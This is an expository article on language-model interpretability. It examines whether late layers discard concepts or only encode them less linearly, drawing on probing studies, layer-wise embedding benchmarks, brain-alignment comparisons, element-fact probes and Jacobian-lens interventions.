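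An invented example shows the difference between losing a concept and making it harder for a linear probe to read. Suppose a middle-layer vector is (*a*, *b*), where each number is 1 or −1 at random and *a* records whether a statement is true. A linear probe can read *a* perfectly. If a later layer turns the vector into (0, *b*), the vector no longer contains *a*. If the layer instead turns it into (*ab*, *b*), no linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right, but the vector still contains all the information, because multiplying its two numbers gives *ab*², which equals *a*.

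A late layer could also leave *a* and *b* as they are and write its prediction along other directions. The concept would stay readable, but the layer would add nothing to it. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes helps to tell these cases apart:

| What late layers do to a concept | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Keep it in a form that is harder to read | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |
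| Keep it readable but add nothing to it | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy levels off |

Most studies use only linear methods, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which of the top two rows applies.

### Which layer describes a text best

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each layer's vectors represent whole texts, using 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The tasks include classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking candidates by relevance. The models were Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba (a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism) and LLM2Vec, which adapts models like Llama to use context from both sides of each token.

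In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the best of many layers with a single one. If the scores of a model's 24 layers differed only by random noise, some earlier layer would still beat the last one in 23 of 24 tasks. But chance doesn't explain gains as large as 16%, or why the best layers cluster around the middle.

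These tasks measure how easy the information in a vector is to use. Grouping and ranking usually compare distances between vectors directly, so a few large coordinates in the last layer could lower the score even if every concept were still there. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports that final layers are rarely the best for recovering psycholinguistic features, which are properties of words that affect how people process them, but adds that lower accuracy with a linear probe is not evidence that the information is absent.

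### Is next-token prediction responsible?

Skean and colleagues also compared how the vectors change with depth in models trained on different objectives. One of their measures, prompt entropy, shows how widely the token vectors of a text spread out. If *Z* holds these vectors, one per row, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

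*S* is 0.69 when the vectors spread equally along two directions, but only 0.06 when 99% of the spread is along one of them.

In Pythia-410M, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stays high throughout. Entropy and several similar measures vary less across BERT's layers than across those of Pythia and Mamba. Pythia and Mamba were trained to predict the next token and BERT to fill in masked words, so this difference suggests that the training objective affects how representations change across layers.

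But BERT also attends to the whole text at once, so it has less need to gather earlier context into the current vector. It was also trained on different text, and it normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. Skean and colleagues describe Mamba's curves as flatter than Pythia's, although both models have the same objective, so architecture must matter too.

Two LLM2Vec models can be compared more closely with Llama 3 because they start from its weights. Both were modified to allow attention in both directions and then trained further. The model with only unsupervised training had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3, and the one with an added supervised phase had lower entropy than Llama 3.

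The drop in entropy is also poor evidence that late layers lose concepts. It occurs in Pythia's middle layers, where the vectors do best on the text tasks. A few very large coordinates, like those Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia-12B, could cause the drop by accounting for most of the vectors' spread.

BERT's last layer also did worse than its intermediate ones on the text tasks, so predicting the *next* token can't be the only cause of a late decline. Having to predict some token at each position may be enough, which would fit the gradient argument.

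Image models give Skean and colleagues better support. They trained probes to recognise ImageNet categories from each layer of five vision transformers. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, did best in its intermediate layers. The other four improved all the way to the last layer:

- ViT learned from labelled images, so its last layer was trained for much the same task as the probe.
- DINOv2 learned to give different views of an image similar representations.
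- MAE fills in missing patches, but a separate decoder does this, so the last layer of the part they tested doesn't have to produce the prediction.
- BEiT fills in missing patches directly from its last layer.

BEiT is the most informative of these because it resembles BERT but shows no late decline. This supports a special role for predicting what comes next, but the comparison includes only one model per method, so other differences between AIM and BEiT could also explain the result.

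### Comparing layers with the brain

Researchers can also test how well a layer describes a text by using it to predict the brain activity of people who hear the same text. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses two sets of recordings. In one, three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In the other, nine people listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded directly from their brains (ECoG).

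For every layer of three OPT and three Pythia models, Cheng and colleagues fitted an affine map from the layer's vectors to the brain recordings. This amounts to stitching by direct matching, with a brain as the target. They then compared each layer's accuracy in predicting brain activity against its next-token loss, read with a tuned lens, and against its intrinsic dimension.

One can estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point about doubles the number of neighbours within it if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in *d* dimensions. Cheng and colleagues applied an estimator based on distances between neighbours to the last-token vectors of 10,000 passages of 20 words from the Pile.

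The last layer always had the lowest next-token loss. The layer that best predicted brain activity was 40–70% of the way through the model, close to the peak in intrinsic dimension. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, intrinsic dimension and the fMRI score both peaked at layer 13, and the ECoG score peaked at layer 12. Across the layers of all six models, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fMRI score and 0.83 with the ECoG score. Next-token loss had weaker correlations with the same scores, at −0.63 and −0.31.

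Cheng and colleagues conclude that models first build an abstract description of the text and then turn it into a prediction. They add that the layers that predict best and the layers that describe best move further apart as models get better at prediction. Linear probe results fit this account, since semantic properties were easiest to read near the layers where intrinsic dimension peaks. High intrinsic dimension alone does not produce a good match with the fMRI recordings, since random features with this property reached a correlation of only about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the models' best layers.

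The fall in intrinsic dimension after the peak is better evidence that information is lost than a lower probe score is. A smooth map from a ten-dimensional set of vectors to a five-dimensional one has to merge some distinct vectors. But the estimate can also fall without any merging, if the model shrinks some directions so much that they hardly affect the distances between neighbours. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't identify which features were lost, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the model might have dropped irrelevant detail and kept the concepts.

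López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found that intermediate layers usually match the brain better than final ones. Most of the studies used linear maps, and several used the same recordings, so they are not 25 independent tests. There were exceptions, such as LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, whose final layers matched the brain best. López-Cardona and colleagues recommend treating the effects of depth as qualitative patterns because the methods vary so much.

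Another study they review compares layers within Whisper, a speech recognition model with an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes the text one token at a time. Similarity between Whisper's representations of different languages peaked in the last layers of the encoder but in the middle-to-late layers of the decoder. If this similarity reflects meaning, the decline near the output appears only in the decoder, which predicts tokens.

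### What the model remembers about magnesium

A model often needs high-level concepts to choose the next token. To complete "The atomic number of magnesium is", for example, it has to represent a fact about magnesium up to the last layer. Late layers might therefore keep the concepts that the next token depends on and drop the others.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, tested something close to this with 50 chemical elements. They gave Llama models unfinished statements, where the next token is the fact, and questions, where the next token is usually a word such as "The". At every layer, they used linear regression on the last token's vector to predict properties of the element, such as its group (its column in the periodic table).

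| Prompt | Accuracy of the probe for the group in late layers |
|---|---|
| Unfinished statement about the group | Stays fairly high |
| Question about the group | Falls, especially in smaller models |
| Unfinished statement about the atomic number | Falls |

In the early and middle layers, the probe recovered an element's group equally well whether the statement was about its group or its atomic number. The late decline therefore depends on what the model is about to output. This is some of the most direct evidence that late layers specialise in predicting the next token, and it also shows that they don't discard facts indiscriminately.

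However, lost information can't simply explain the last row, because an element's atomic number determines its group. If the last vector is enough to output "12", it is enough to identify magnesium and therefore group 2. A linear probe may fail because the group jumps from 2 for magnesium to 13 for aluminium, the next element.

High accuracy from a nonlinear probe can mean either that the model still represents the concept or that the probe computes it from other information. For example, a probe could learn the periodic table and use it to recover an element's group even if the model no longer represents the group.

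Real loss is more plausible for the question prompts, because the first word of the answer, "The", doesn't depend on the element. Even if the top layers drop the fact at that position, the model can still answer after writing "The", because attention can fetch the fact from lower-layer vectors at earlier positions.

Lei and Cooper also changed the model's vectors directly. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, they replaced the vector at the last token with one they had calculated for a chosen element from the arrangement of the other elements. At layer 20, the best version produced an atomic number within 2 of the correct one for 72% of the elements. When they replaced the vector after layer 30, the model increasingly output words instead of numbers.

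They suggest that later layers may perform other computations, or that the change came too late to affect what the model had already computed at other positions. Layer 30 is less than 40% of the way through the model, so the failure is weak evidence about late layers.

### Information that stays readable

Some probes remain accurate in late layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used probes to estimate how many tokens Qwen3-4B still had to write while it solved school maths problems. The average error fell mainly in the middle third of the layers and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The late layers therefore kept this information without improving it, even though the remaining length rarely determines the next token.

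In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy from the last layer's vector at the full stop. The next token would normally begin a new sentence, so the vector contained more information than was needed to predict it. However, recovering three words from a simple sentence is easier than recovering an abstract concept.

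A probe's accuracy can also recover after a decline. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the current token very well in the earliest layers, but that their accuracy then drops, partly recovers in later layers, and falls again near the end.

In a decoder-only model, this recovery suggests that the vector kept the current token's identity through the middle layers. If it had lost the identity, later layers could only have guessed it from the earlier tokens, because no information reaches a position from later ones. The fall near the end is harder to interpret because no layers remain in which accuracy could recover.

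### New results in late layers

A readable concept might still play no part in the model's later computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this by changing concepts inside Anthropic's Claude models. They found the concepts with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a layer's vector affects what the model outputs now and later:

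$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at position *t* in layer $\ell$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position *t′*. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts gives one matrix per layer. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show words that the model could use later but is not about to write.

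To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that component for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model evidently uses the concept to choose the next token. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer did, so the last layers may no longer need the concept.

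An arithmetic example provides stronger evidence that fairly late layers still produce new content. Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first at about 71% of the model's depth and 42 first about 8% later, while the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Changing the vectors confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at these depths. A simple switch to token prediction halfway through the model can't explain this, because 21 and 42 are intermediate steps that the model never writes down.

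In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found abstract content that persisted across neighbouring tokens from about 38% to 92% of the depth. When they asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, it showed the next piece of the word the model was copying.

That final change fits the idea that the last layers are for predicting the next token, but it also follows partly from how the lens works. At the last layer, $J_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the lens shows the model's own next-token prediction whatever else the vector contains. The vector could still encode "orange" along directions that hardly affect the output. Linear and nonlinear probes for the fruit, trained on activations from the last 8% of the layers while the model copies unrelated sentences, would better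 test whether the concept has gone.
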